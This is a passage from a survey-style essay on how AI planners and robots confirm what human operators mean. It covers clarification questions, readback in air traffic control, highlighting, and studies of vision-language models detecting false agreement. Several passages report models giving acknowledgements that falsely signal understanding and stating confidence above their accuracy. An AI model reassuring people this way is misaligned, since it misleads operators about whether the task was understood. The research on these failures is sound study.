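REVOIR also allows for corrections after the fact. In a question-answering test where the user could correct a wrong answer, it asked fewer questions than the other methods and needed fewer questions and corrections combined. A planner can also rely on later corrections if the operator is watching and mistakes are easy to undo, as with Hough and Schlangen's robot arm, which the user can correct in mid-movement. These conditions do not hold for the warehouse operator, who sits in an office and will not see the wrong crate until it is in bay 3, or for a deleted file, which may be impossible to recover.

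Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what else the operator is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers the case where one person helps with several tasks. An agent that searches for the missing information itself leaves the person free to help with the other tasks, and an agent with work that doesn't depend on the answer can ask early and carry on while it waits. This favours having the warehouse planner ask about B17 at once and move other crates in the meantime. Doing so also lengthens the time between when the planner looked at the door and when it acts on the answer.

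Some measures of success penalize questions too crudely. *PACT* (2026) proposes "clarification utility", which is accuracy divided by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that asks once at every step and is right 95 per cent of the time scores 0.475, while one that never asks and is right 60 per cent of the time scores 0.60. That ranking may be fair for packing paper, but it is plainly wrong for solvents, because the measure penalizes every question equally and doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be.

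A planner can also make questions easier to answer. In *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026), a service robot generates candidate tasks from a vague request and multiplies two scores for each: how relevant the task is to the situation, and how likely this user is to want help with it. The robot learns the second score by comparing the tasks the user does alone with those the user hands over. It then suggests the top candidate or candidates. When a university receptionist says "assist the student", it offers to escort the student to the washroom. In the crate example, the planner would name B17 and the operator would only have to say yes, but the operator could easily do so without checking which crate is on the left.

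## Showing the operator what the planner has understood

The operator can't tell which crate the planner has chosen until the planner gives some sign. In Clark's account, this sign belongs to the acceptance phase. The planner can reply "OK", repeat "the blue crate by the door", describe the crate as it appears in the world model, light it up, or show a photograph or a label. The operator can answer yes to any of these, but some let far more mistakes through than others.

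Suppose the planner has chosen crate B42 but the operator means B17. The operator can notice the mistake only if the planner's sign does not also fit B17, and only if they compare the sign with the crate they have in mind instead of just agreeing.

| What the planner shows | Example | Mistakes it can expose | Mistakes it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare acceptance | "OK" | The message never arrived | Any error about the words or the object |
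| The operator's words | "The blue crate by the door" | A misheard or missing word | The right words with the wrong crate |
| A description from the world model | "A blue box with a dented lid, right of the door" | The wrong crate, or a crate that the planner perceives wrongly | The wrong crate, if the description fits both or the two sides picture different viewpoints |
| Pointing or highlighting | A spot of light on B42 | The wrong crate, if the operator can see the spot | A neighbouring crate, if the pointing is imprecise |
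| A photograph | A picture of B42 | The wrong crate, if the two look different | A lookalike, or a crate that has moved since the picture |
| An identifier | "B42" | The wrong crate, if the operator knows the labels | A wrong label in the inventory |

The best way to show a referent depends on the object. If a software agent has to delete "last year's budget", a thumbnail is nearly useless because most spreadsheets look alike at that size. The full file path is much better because it distinguishes files with the same name in different folders.

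Designers also decide whether the operator must reply before the robot acts. *A Survey on Dialogue Management in Human-Robot Interaction* (Reimann, Kunneman et al., 2023) reviewed 68 papers on robots that hold spoken conversations, 24 of which described robots that could ask for confirmation. With an explicit request, such as "Do you want...?", the robot waits for an answer. With an implicit one, such as "I will now...", it announces the action and lets the user cancel it. Delivery and navigation robots often ask for confirmation because their mistakes are harder to correct afterwards.

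Asking the operator for explicit confirmation does not necessarily reveal more of the binding than announcing the action. An operator could answer yes to "Do you want me to move the blue crate?" without learning that the planner has selected B42. "I will now move B42, on the right" identifies the crate, so the operator can object if it is wrong. However, after an announcement the planner treats silence as agreement, even though the operator may be silent because they have stepped away.

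### "Got it" against a description

*Collaborative Effort towards Common Ground in Situated Human-Robot Dialogue* (Chai, She and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that shows how much can stay hidden when one party simply accepts what the other says. A participant and a NAO, a small humanoid robot, faced a table with ten everyday objects. The participant had a sheet with secret names for six of them and had to teach the robot these names. In a sample dialogue, the participant first checks that the robot can see a toy car, then asks about a blue can behind it. The robot replies that it sees no blue can but does see a blue object it doesn't recognise, then points to the object and asks whether it is the can. The participant says yes and adds that the can is called Mary.

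The robot keeps two graphs to follow such a conversation. The dialogue graph has a node for each thing either party mentions, with properties such as "blue" and "can", and edges for relations such as "behind". The vision graph has a node for each object the camera detects, with its position, its colour values and, if the robot recognises it, its type. A matching algorithm searches for the best overall match between the two graphs and tolerates some mismatched properties. In the sample dialogue, the vision system had labelled the can "unknown", but the robot could still propose it because the object was blue and stood behind the car. The robot stores a name for an object only after the participant accepts the robot's confirmation.

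Relations between objects can make up for much of a computer's poor object recognition. *Collaborative Language Grounding Toward Situated Human-Robot Dialogue* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2016) describes a test on recorded conversations in which a simple vision program failed to recognise 85 per cent of the objects. Graph matching, which used these relations, still found the right object for 66 per cent of the misrecognised ones, a gain of over 27 per cent on a method that ignored relations.

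In the 2014 experiment, Chai and colleagues made the robot fail to recognise 10 or 30 per cent of the objects in the low-mismatch dialogues and 60 or 90 per cent in the high-mismatch ones. They also varied its replies. In the bare condition, the robot said "Got it" when its confidence in a match was at least 80 per cent, "I think I see it, is that correct?" when it was between 25 and 80 per cent, and "I don't see it" when it was below 25 per cent. In the description condition, it added what it perceived, as in "Sure, the orange bottle is Eric". The robot pointed in both conditions, although its gestures were not always precise on a crowded table.

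Twenty-four people each completed four tasks, which gave 96 dialogues. A hidden researcher typed in what the participants said to avoid speech recognition errors, but the robot did the rest automatically. A dialogue ended when the participant believed the robot had learned all six names. If the robot learned nothing for three minutes, the experimenters stopped the task.

| Mismatch | Robot's reply | Participant believed the robot knew all six names | Average number of names the robot had right in those dialogues |
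|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Bare acceptance | 17 of 24 (71%) | 3.47 |
| Low | Description | 6 of 24 (25%) | 3.67 |
| High | Bare acceptance | 14 of 24 (58%) | 2.36 |
| High | Description | 6 of 24 (25%) | 3.67 |

The third row is worrying because those 14 people believed they had each taught the robot six names, but on average it had fewer than two and a half of them right. Over the 14 dialogues, participants wrongly thought the robot had learned about 51 names correctly. With descriptions, the corresponding figure under high mismatch was 14 names over six dialogues.

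Chai and colleagues conclude that a bare acceptance can make people believe they share common ground when they don't, and that a description can reveal the error. They are probably right, but the percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The fall from 58 to 25 per cent may be partly due to the robot making more mistakes about what words referred to, rather than to better-informed people withholding their agreement. Every dialogue that fell short did so because the robot had learned nothing for three minutes. The descriptions made that more likely, because each one introduced new things that the participant's next "it" could refer to. Under high mismatch, the robot correctly tracked which expressions referred to the same thing 74 per cent of the time with bare acceptances, but only 60 per cent with descriptions.

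The comparison of names is also weak evidence. It includes only six dialogues from each description condition, and these may have been the easiest ones. Across both levels of mismatch, the main effect of the robot's replies on correct names was marginal (p = 0.083), and under low mismatch the two averages hardly differ.

A second round of tests gives firmer support. Participants repeated the 53 tasks that the experimenters had stopped, this time with a researcher correcting the robot's interpretation of their words. In 28 of these dialogues, the participant ended up believing that the robot knew all the names. Under high mismatch, the robot had an average of 3.25 of the six names right with bare acceptances and 4.50 with descriptions. Under low mismatch, it averaged 4.75 with bare acceptances and 4.36 with descriptions. This interaction was significant (p = 0.010), which suggests that a description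 helps when the robot sees poorly and adds little when it sees well. However, the samples are again small, and the participants had already practised on the same scenes. No condition averaged five correct names, even with the researcher's corrections.

### Descriptions the operator can check

Descriptions can work even when the two sides never agree on what an object is. The research group had earlier studied pairs of people in which a director saw a normal picture and a matcher saw a version degraded by a simple vision program. In one dialogue from Chai and colleagues' 2016 article, the director mentions a blue cup in the corner, and the matcher replies that it is a blue square, not a cup. The director accepts this and moves on to a yellow pepper just below, which looks to the matcher like an orange-yellow apple. When the director gives the pepper's name, the matcher asks whether this is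 the object at the bottom left of the group, because there is also something like a yellow pepper at the upper right. If the matcher had only said "got it", the director would not have known which of the two objects the matcher had attached the name to.

Describing an object also helps the robot understand the next sentence. When the robot introduces "a blue square", it has already linked those words to an object in its vision graph. If the person accepts the description, the matching algorithm can hold that link fixed and work outwards from it. Adding this pattern to a version of the algorithm that also handled groups of objects raised its accuracy on the target objects by more than 18 percentage points.

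However, the robot's own terms can be hard to understand. In another example from the article, a person would say "the blue cup next to the panda", while the robot can say only "the small white blue object, next to a big object". Coordinates would be more exact but even less helpful. The planner needs to choose properties that the operator can check and that the other candidates lack. If both crates have dented lids, mentioning the dent doesn't help the operator tell them apart.

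A description can also repeat the operator's own words without anyone noticing. In the sample dialogue with the NAO, the robot ends by replying that the blue can is Mary. "Blue" came from its camera, but "can" came from the participant, since the vision system had never recognised a can. A language model that phrases the planner's replies could do the same on a larger scale. If it takes "blue crate by the door" from the operator's message instead of from the record for B42, the reply sounds like independent evidence but only repeats what the operator said.

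### Highlights and hesitation

A system that highlights an object doesn't have to describe it in words. In *A Comparison of Visualisation Methods for Disambiguating Verbal Requests in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sibirtseva, Karaoguz and colleagues, 2018), 29 people asked a YuMi industrial robot for Lego blocks by colour and shape. The system highlighted every block that fitted the request and removed highlights as the person added details. If the remaining blocks had the same colour and shape, it displayed numbers next to them. As soon as only one block was left, the robot picked it up without waiting for confirmation.

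Each participant tried three displays: a monitor with live video of the table, a projector that lit up the blocks themselves, and a Microsoft HoloLens, a headset that adds images to the wearer's view. Participants made mistakes in about 1 per cent of turns with the projector, 2 per cent with the monitor and 4 per cent with the headset. A mistake meant describing the wrong block to the robot, or picking up the wrong one when the robot requested a block by highlighting it. The overall effect of the display was significant. The paper also reports a significant difference between the projector and the headset but prints p = 1.0 beside it, so the ranking needs some caution. The time people took to make a request did not differ significantly between displays.

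Twenty-five of the 29 participants preferred the projector. With the monitor, they had to keep matching the video to the table, and the headset's narrow field of view sometimes made them lose track of the whole workspace. The table was flat, nearly all the blocks were in plain view, and a hidden person extracted the colours and shapes from what the participants said. Sibirtseva and colleagues deliberately left out a condition in which the robot pointed or asked questions, so the study doesn't show whether any of the displays works better than asking "B17 or B42?"

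Highlighting every candidate, instead of only the chosen object, can help an operator notice one the planner has missed. If a pallet hides B42 from the planner's camera, only B17 lights up. An operator standing at the door would see B42 next to it, unlit, and realise that the planner had missed it. The operator in the office has only the monitor, and wouldn't see B42 either if the picture comes from the same camera. A highlight also doesn't show whether the planner has stored the crate or its location, so the operator can't tell whether the planner will fetch B17 or whatever stands in that place.

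A robot with no screen, projector or voice can still show how sure it is. In a follow-up to their work with the puzzle-piece arm, Hough and Schlangen (2017), in *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It*, made the arm move more slowly when it was less confident and wait longer above a piece before grabbing it. For choosing a piece, they took the robot's confidence to be the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest pieces, and set

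waiting time = 3 seconds × (1 − confidence).

With the invented scores for the crates, 0.62 for B17 and 0.33 for B42, the gap is 0.29, so the robot would hover for about 2.1 seconds. With scores of 0.80 and 0.15, it would hover for about one second.

They compared this version with one that moved at a constant maximum speed and always waited 1.5 seconds. Eleven students watched videos of both and rated the robot's confidence after each piece. Their ratings correlated with its internal confidence at 0.73 for the version that hesitated and 0.40 for the other, a significant difference. The students also rated how well the robot had understood, and these ratings correlated closely with its internal measure for both versions (0.92 and 0.84). People can apparently see some doubt in movement alone. But the students only watched, and the study did not test whether people giving instructions would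 catch more errors.

Hesitation also shows only that the robot is unsure. An operator who sees it hover over B42 has to guess what else it is considering. If the planner is confidently wrong, the robot moves briskly to the wrong crate, and its speed wrongly reassures the operator. The direction of the movement would still reveal the mistake, but only to someone who is watching.

### Reading the words back

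Air traffic controllers and pilots routinely use repetition as a safety check. The controller gives a clearance, such as a new altitude or radio frequency, the pilot reads it back, and the controller checks that the readback is correct. The check fails if the pilot reads it back incorrectly and the controller does not notice.

Both failures are rare in recordings of en-route traffic, the stretch of a flight between airports. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) reports 27 errors in 3,576 clearances, from 47 hours of tape from eight American centres. Controllers missed three of them. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) reports nine errors in 1,169 clearances and instructions recorded in June 2016, of which controllers missed two. The error rate was just under 0.8 per cent in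 both studies. Controllers missed 11 and 22 per cent of the errors, but there were too few cases for these percentages to be precise.

Other settings look worse. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work on airport towers in which controllers left 40 per cent of errors uncorrected. It also cites a study of the airspace around airports that found an error rate of 6 per cent, with controllers missing 92 per cent of the errors, though the study's different method of analysis may explain much of the gap. Missed errors seldom lead to an accident or even a near miss. Chen and colleagues estimate from rough national figures that there is one runway incursion, in which an aircraft is on a runway without permission, for every 163,000 missed errors. A pilot may misspeak and still do the right thing, and controllers keep watching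 the aircraft after the readback, a second check that the warehouse operator lacks.

Long messages cause a disproportionate share of errors. In Cardosi's tapes, pilots incorrectly read back 0.4 per cent of clearances with one piece of information and 1.4 per cent of those with four. Clearances with five or more pieces made up about 4 per cent of the total but 26 per cent of the errors. Shorter messages can also go wrong. In one, a controller gave an altitude, an altimeter setting and a speed of 200 knots, and the pilot read back 300 knots and a wrong altimeter setting. The controller corrected the altimeter setting, which came last, but missed the speed. Cardosi comments that "we are all set up to hear what we expect to hear". An operator reading a planner's five-step summary is in much the same position as that controller, especially if the summary repeats the operator's own phrases.

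Readback works as well as it does because pilots repeat values, such as a heading of 330 or a radio frequency, that have the same referent for everyone on the channel. An operator and a planner can agree on the words "the blue crate by the door" and still match them to different crates. If the operator speaks, repeating the phrase does expose recognition errors, which can be common; the speech recogniser in Hough and Schlangen's robot had a word error rate of 20 per cent. If the operator types, there are no such errors to expose, and a program can copy the sentence back without having looked for a crate.

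Even in aviation, a pilot can repeat every number in a clearance correctly but be wrong about the referent, the aircraft the controller is addressing. On Cardosi's tapes, one pilot accepted a clearance that the controller had meant for another aircraft. The call sign, an aircraft's name on the radio, is the part of the pilot's reply that can reveal this mistake.

People can also use different words for the same referent. In 29 exchanges, the pilot answered with a call sign that differed from the controller's, and in 18 of them nobody corrected it. Cardosi found no evidence of a second aircraft in any of the 29. One crew called their flight 3-62 while the controller kept calling it 3-60, through an approach clearance and a change of frequency. The controller could still recognise the flight by its position on the display and the pilot's voice.

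A checker that compared the controller's instruction with the pilot's readback word by word would raise many false alarms. Chen and colleagues looked at 150 exchanges between ground control and pilots at John F. Kennedy airport in New York. In one, the controller told the pilot to turn right on taxiway Alfa and stop short of Juliet. The pilot's readback left out the right turn, and the controller did not correct the omission, possibly because turning right was the only sensible way to go. Automatic checkers also have to distinguish harmless omissions from errors. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* reports that a combination of written rules and a trained classifier detected 81 per cent of readback errors in real en-route recordings.

 

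Language models can handle looser wording. *SCOPE* (2026) describes two cases that a simpler component of its system had judged wrongly. In one, a language model caught a heading of 330 that had become "30", and in the other it accepted a reworded approach clearance. Two selected examples are weak evidence of accuracy, and even an accurate checker of this kind would miss some errors, because *SCOPE* and the system in *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) compare one message with another. Such a checker would find nothing wrong if the warehouse planner read back "the blue crate by the door" and sent the robot to B42.

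Readback also works well for crates and files that have identifiers, because a label can single out one object just as a frequency singles out one channel. Once confirmed, an identifier can also be sent directly to the machine. Lennertz and colleagues made their recordings before the Federal Aviation Administration was due to introduce text messages for routine clearances in Kansas City. They expected a text message to reach only the intended aircraft, and some cockpit equipment to load the new frequency directly, so that the pilot could not misdial it. The controller could still send the wrong clearance, and the pilot could still misread it. In the warehouse, the equivalent would be to send the robot the label "B17" once the operator has confirmed it, so that no program has to interpret "the blue crate by the door" again.

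An operator can check a label such as "B17" only if they know which crate it refers to. Someone who remembers a blue crate but not its number has to take the label on trust. A picture next to the label helps, because the operator can check the picture while the robot uses the label. But if the inventory has the wrong label for the crate in the picture, the operator confirms one crate and the robot looks for another.

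## How well current models detect false agreement

If an operator approves a picture of one crate while the robot looks for another, the operator has no reason to suspect a mistake. The planner could still catch the mistake if it could detect that the operator means a different crate from the one the robot is looking for. This is harder than resolving the reference, because the planner must also infer which crate the operator has in mind, and most of the evidence for that is in the conversation.

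Some models appear to treat possible common ground as if it were already established. If the operator and the planner can both see crate B17, it is possible common ground. It becomes established common ground only once they have exchanged enough evidence that they both mean B17 by "the blue crate".

### Two maps and a parked van

The most direct test uses recordings from the HCRC Map Task corpus, which Anne Anderson and colleagues published in 1991. In each of its 128 conversations, one person (the giver) describes a route marked on their map, and another (the follower) has to draw it on a similar map. Neither can see the other's map, and the maps differ on purpose. Some landmarks are missing from one map, some have different names, and some appear twice on the giver's map but only once on the follower's.

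In one example, the giver's map shows two parked vans, and the follower's map shows only the lower one. The giver says "the parked van", meaning the upper one. The follower sees only one van, assumes it is the right one and has no reason to ask. The warehouse planner is in the follower's position when a pallet hides B42 from its camera.

*Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2025) records which landmark the speaker meant and which one the listener understood for each of 13,077 expressions in these conversations. GPT-5 did the labelling, and one of the researchers checked 504 expressions by hand and found errors in 5.6 per cent. Speaker and listener meant the same landmark in 72.1 per cent of cases. Another 26.0 per cent were pending, for example because the listener had not found the landmark yet or had asked what the speaker meant. Only 239 expressions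 (1.8 per cent) were misunderstandings in which each person had a different landmark in mind.

False agreement is rare between people who can talk freely, and much of it involves duplicated landmarks. References to these landmarks make up 7 per cent of the expressions but 115 of the 239 misunderstandings. Listeners misunderstood 12 per cent of references to duplicated landmarks, compared with 0.2 per cent of references to landmarks that were identical on both maps.

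The true number of misunderstandings may be higher, since GPT-5 could recognise only those that left a trace in the conversation. It also saw both maps, which neither person did. In one conversation, the giver mistook the end of the route for its start, and the two people misunderstood each other for nearly half of it. GPT-5 missed this from the beginning. Li and colleagues attribute the failure partly to an "omniscient bias", in which a model that sees both maps overestimates how much each person knows.

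### What a model concludes from the maps

In *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, the same three researchers (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) then used these labels to test five other open vision-language models. The models came from the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 families and had between 2 and 12 billion parameters. Each was given a transcript with one expression marked and had to answer yes or no to whether the two people currently meant the same landmark. "No" was correct for both pending cases and misunderstandings. The models read the conversation without taking part, a role that is also harder for people. Michael Schober and Herbert Clark showed in 1989 that overhearers understand less than the person being spoken to, who can ask questions.

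Most of the results concern Qwen3-VL-8B, the best of the five models in a preliminary test. With only the transcript, it scored a macro-F1 of 0.591. F1 combines how many of the cases where an answer is correct the model finds with how often the model is right when it gives that answer. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", and a model that always answered "yes" would score about 0.42 here. Adding pictures of both maps raised the score to 0.671, but the share of non-aligned cases the model detected fell from 0.677 to 0.518, while the share of aligned cases it recognised rose from 0.590 to 0.822.

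Li and colleagues also gave the model one map, a written description of the maps, blank grey images, or maps from an unrelated conversation. The last three columns of the table show the model's accuracy on each kind of case.

| What the model received besides the transcript | "Yes" answers | Aligned | Pending | Misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.5% | 59.0% | 69.1% | 47.3% |
| Both maps | 72.7% | 82.2% | 52.3% | 45.6% |
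| Giver's map only | 79.1% | 87.9% | 44.1% | 37.2% |
| Follower's map only | 79.4% | 87.2% | 41.9% | 25.5% |
| Names of the landmarks on each map | 67.5% | 75.6% | 54.4% | 37.2% |
| Names and a list of the differences | 71.6% | 81.0% | 54.0% | 36.8% |
| Two blank images | 18.4% | 22.0% | 91.3% | 86.6% |
| Two unrelated maps | 19.3% | 22.2% | 88.6% | 85.8% |

Blank and unrelated images made the model answer no most of the time, which is why it caught so many misunderstandings with them. These controls rule out the simplest explanation, that any picture makes the model answer yes. Written lists of landmarks had nearly the same effect as the real maps, so the effect comes from the information about the landmarks, whether it is given as images or text. Li and colleagues conclude that the model treats the presence of a landmark on the maps as evidence that the two people have agreed on it. The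 result for the list of differences supports this conclusion, because the model caught only 37 per cent of the misunderstandings even though the list explicitly stated which landmark appeared twice on the giver's map.

It is debatable whether the two maps bias the model. With them, it answered yes 72.7 per cent of the time, close to the 72.1 per cent of expressions that were aligned, whereas without them it answered yes too rarely. The maps also helped it distinguish aligned from non-aligned expressions, because its accuracy rose more on the aligned ones than it fell on the others. But its errors shifted towards false acceptances, which are more dangerous. Of the 3,642 non-aligned expressions, the model wrongly accepted about 1,180 without maps and about 1,760 with them. If a planner made the same judgment before lifting a crate, wrongly rejecting an agreement would usually lead to one more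 question, while wrongly accepting one could send the robot off with the wrong crate.

Nearly all of this loss came from pending cases. On the 239 misunderstandings, the model did slightly worse than a coin toss both with no maps and with both maps, and the difference between the two conditions was well within chance (p = 0.72). With only the follower's map, it caught about a quarter of them, a large and clearly significant drop. This condition matters most for planners, because a planner also receives instructions and has only its own view of the scene. With both maps, the model could at least compare them for differences.

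Detection also depends on how much of the transcript the model sees. In the results above, the transcript ran to the end of the current leg of the route, so it often included later corrections. When the transcript stopped at the line with the marked expression, Qwen3-VL-8B detected 86 per cent of non-aligned cases without maps and 50 per cent with both maps. A planner has to decide at about that point, before the operator has had a chance to object.

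Li and colleagues consider calibration their strongest evidence of over-prediction. They used the probability the model gave its answer as its confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. With both maps, the gap was 0.094 on aligned cases and 0.403 on non-aligned ones. Without maps, it was 0.263 and 0.235. Much of this restates the earlier result. With both maps, the model's average confidence was 0.91, and it was right on 82 per cent of aligned cases and 52 per cent of the others, so we would expect gaps of roughly 0.09 and 0.39. The figures do show that low confidence would not have given a planner much warning of the errors.

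The other four models differed. Providing both maps raised the share of "yes" answers from 48 to 71 per cent for Qwen3-VL-2B and from 28 to 40 per cent for Gemma-3-4B, but lowered it from 37 to 23 per cent for Qwen3-VL-4B. Gemma-3-12B rarely answered "yes" with or without the maps. The Gemma models also read the maps less accurately, which may have weakened any effect. Some models therefore treat possible common ground as established, and designers would have to test their own.

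### When the model takes part

A model that only overhears a conversation cannot ask which van the giver means. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model took part in an online version of the tangram experiment. The director described 12 baskets in order, and the matcher picked them out from a set of 16. The baskets had no obvious names, and partners could type as many messages as they liked. Each of the 89 pairs played four rounds with the same baskets in a new order. The AI partner was GPT-5.2, with reasoning switched off so that it would reply quickly.

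| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in the first round | Average change per round, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 32 | About 80% | +4.0 |
| AI | AI | 18 | 92% | −5.3 |
| AI | Human | 17 | About 85% | −15.3 |
| Human | AI | 22 | The lowest of the four | −1.1 (not significant) |

The pairs in the last row are the closest to an operator instructing a planner. Their accuracy started low and did not improve, and they used more words and turns than any other pairs. In the two-person pairs, descriptions got shorter, as they had with the tangrams in 1986, and accuracy rose above 90 per cent.

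GPT-5.2 was prompted to confirm when necessary, but it often confirmed whether or not there was any doubt, and in some sessions it ended every turn with a confirmation question. As matcher, it typically repeated the whole description of the basket it was placing, whereas people usually just wrote "ok" or "got it". Sometimes GPT-5.2 chose the wrong basket even after a confirmation question had led to a correction. Repeating the description or writing "got it" doesn't show that the matcher has found the right object, though human matchers working with human directors usually had.

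Some of the lost accuracy had causes other than false agreement. As director, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds and added new details to descriptions that had already worked. Some human matchers tried asking questions and then gave up. Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed no ability to build common ground, but their follow-up tests leave some room for doubt. With reasoning switched on, pairs of GPT-5.2 models got 92 to 100 per cent right in the fourth round, compared with 77 per cent in the main experiment. They ran each setting only once or twice, so this is weak evidence at most. Pairs that combined GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro fell to 50 per cent by the fourth round, whichever model directed.

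*When Seeing Is Not Enough* (Wang and Rambow, 2026) separates matching a description to a picture from getting the missing information. Eight models played the matcher with four sets of pictures: dogs, two sets of baskets, and tangrams. GPT-5.4 played the director, using descriptions people had written or spoken in earlier experiments. There were four conditions: the matcher received a full description and could not ask questions, received the same description and could ask questions, started with one uninformative detail, or started with no information and could ask only yes/no questions. The table gives the percentage of pictures each model identified correctly.

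| Model | Full description, no questions | Full description, questions allowed | One vague detail | No description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 71.4 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1 | 69.4 | 65.5 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.8 | 65.3 | 54.5 | 37.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.0 | 60.0 | 58.4 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.8 | 50.5 | 44.0 | 23.9 |
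| GPT-5.4 Mini | 47.9 | 49.0 | 37.1 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.6 | 35.0 | 35.3 | 21.6 |

People in the original conversations identified about 97 per cent of the referents. The comparison favours them, because Wang and Rambow kept only conversations in which people had done well, and none of those people had to start from nothing. Still, most of the models failed on a third or more of the descriptions that had been good enough for a person, even when the models could ask questions.

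The third column of scores is encouraging for the crate problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did at least as well with a vague detail and the chance to ask questions as they did with the full description and no chance to ask. Strong models can apparently make up for a poor description by asking questions, at least when the director answers every one patiently.

The best evidence on how well the models detect false agreement is how rarely they revised their choices. They could revise an earlier choice whenever they could ask questions, and a later description that fitted a picture they had already chosen might have alerted them to a mistake. Yet the eight models made only 49 revisions in the main experiment, 26 of which corrected an error. Across the two conditions in which revisions occurred, about 3,500 choices were still wrong at the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 17 revisions, 13 of which corrected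 an error, while GPT-5.4 made six, none of which did. The models' stated confidence was also usually higher than their accuracy, especially when they had little or no description to start from.

### How rarely models ask

Models seldom initiate clarification in ordinary use. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. The models asked for or offered clarification in 2 per cent of their turns, compared with 6 per cent for users. Users also asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models did.

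The threefold difference is between assistants and the people they assist, whose roles call for different behaviour. When people played the assistant in a third set of conversations, they also clarified in only 2 per cent of their turns, compared with 3 per cent for their users. Users' corrections are better evidence that models ask too little. They made up 18 per cent of users' turns with a model and 3 per cent with a human assistant, though the tasks differed. Shaikh and colleagues also found that the models produced too many acknowledgements, which gave users the false impression that they had been understood.

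The models discussed above date from 2025 or earlier. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on a puzzle in which a person describes pieces and a model picks them from a set of 24 that the person cannot see. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5 per cent of instructions, GPT-5 asked on 16.7 per cent, and GPT-5.5 fell in between.

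When Poelitz and colleagues separately asked the models how likely each piece was to be the right one, the answers became less certain as instructions became vaguer. But similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19 to 50 per cent while barely changing the stated uncertainty. This matters in the warehouse, where the difficulty comes from a second blue crate. People who read only the model's usual message seldom caught its mistakes, accepting 78 per cent of its wrong placements.

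### Whether larger models or training would help

These weaknesses are partly due to the models being small or old, so the next generation may reduce them. In every family that Wang and Rambow tested at two sizes, the larger model identified more pictures in all four conditions. A planner that picks the right crate more often produces fewer false agreements to detect.

It is much less clear whether larger models are also better at detecting the false agreements that remain. In *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, Qwen3-VL-2B outscored the 4B version when both had the maps, and Gemma-3-4B outscored the 12B version. Results from such small models are weak evidence about frontier models, but GPT-5.5, which is frontier-scale, asked less often than GPT-5 in the puzzle. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon may do much better, but none of these studies tested them, and there seem to be no published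 results for them on this kind of task.

More reasoning helps somewhat. On the tangrams, it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 52 to 61 per cent when the model could ask questions but made almost no difference when it could not. Reasoning may have helped GPT-5.4 ask better questions, but GPT-5.4 Mini improved from 17 to 31 per cent while asking almost none. The benefit levelled off between medium and high reasoning effort.

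Designers can get models to ask more questions. Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 real user requests that tests whether a model asks when it should and otherwise answers. Seven standard models averaged 23 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing, because they almost never asked. A small Llama model reached 54 per cent when a second model predicted which requests would cause trouble and added an instruction to ask. The comparison favours this method somewhat, since predictors of the same type had selected the benchmark's requests.

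Training can also teach a model when to stop asking. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) used shopping dialogues in which a customer asks, for example, "What size is that jacket?" when several jackets fit the description. The model gains 1 point for naming the right item, loses 1 for naming a wrong one and loses 0.1 for each question. Under this scoring, a question that is sure to identify the item is worth asking whenever the model's best guess is less than 95 per cent likely to be right. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate an ideal questioner. Then, leaving that model unchanged, they trained a small separate component to choose at each turn between the question and the answer the model proposed. This component learned to ask the right number of questions more consistently than two established reinforcement-learning methods did.

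Neither approach addresses the case of the parked van. In the shopping task, the model receives a complete list of candidates and a scripted customer answers every question truthfully, so the model always has a chance to ask before the two settle on different items. If the list contains only one item, the correct move is to answer at once. With the same training, the follower would see one van on the map and drive to the wrong one without asking. A planner would make the same mistake if B42 were hidden behind a pallet.

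People in the map conversations sometimes cleared up a false agreement by saying where they thought the landmark was. In one conversation, the giver's map had two vast meadows and the follower's had one. The follower asked "a vast meadow?" and the giver confirmed, but they had different meadows in mind. The misunderstanding ended when the follower added that the meadow was just below the blacksmith's. The follower hadn't noticed any ambiguity and was only describing the map. The agreement did not last, because the giver later returned to the other meadow, which was not on the follower's map.

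## Confirming the action and its effects

An operator and a planner may agree on an object but not on what to do with it. In a kitchen, "clear the table" could mean carrying the plates to the sink, putting everything away, or wiping the surface. To a software agent with access to a database, it could mean deleting all the rows in a table or deleting the table itself. "Archive the account" could mean hiding the account from a list, blocking its login, or exporting the data and deleting the original. If the planner asks "account 5531?" and the operator says yes, they have confirmed the account but not which of these actions the operator wants.

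An operation's name can leave many of its effects unspecified. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a customer who wants to cancel as much of an order as the shop still allows. The phone has arrived, but the phone case has not shipped. The correct result changes four values: the case's status to "cancelled", its refund to 35, its refund method to "split" to match the original payment, and the order's status to "partially cancelled". The phone's record stays the same. A planner could run an operation called "cancel order" on the right order and still refund the phone.

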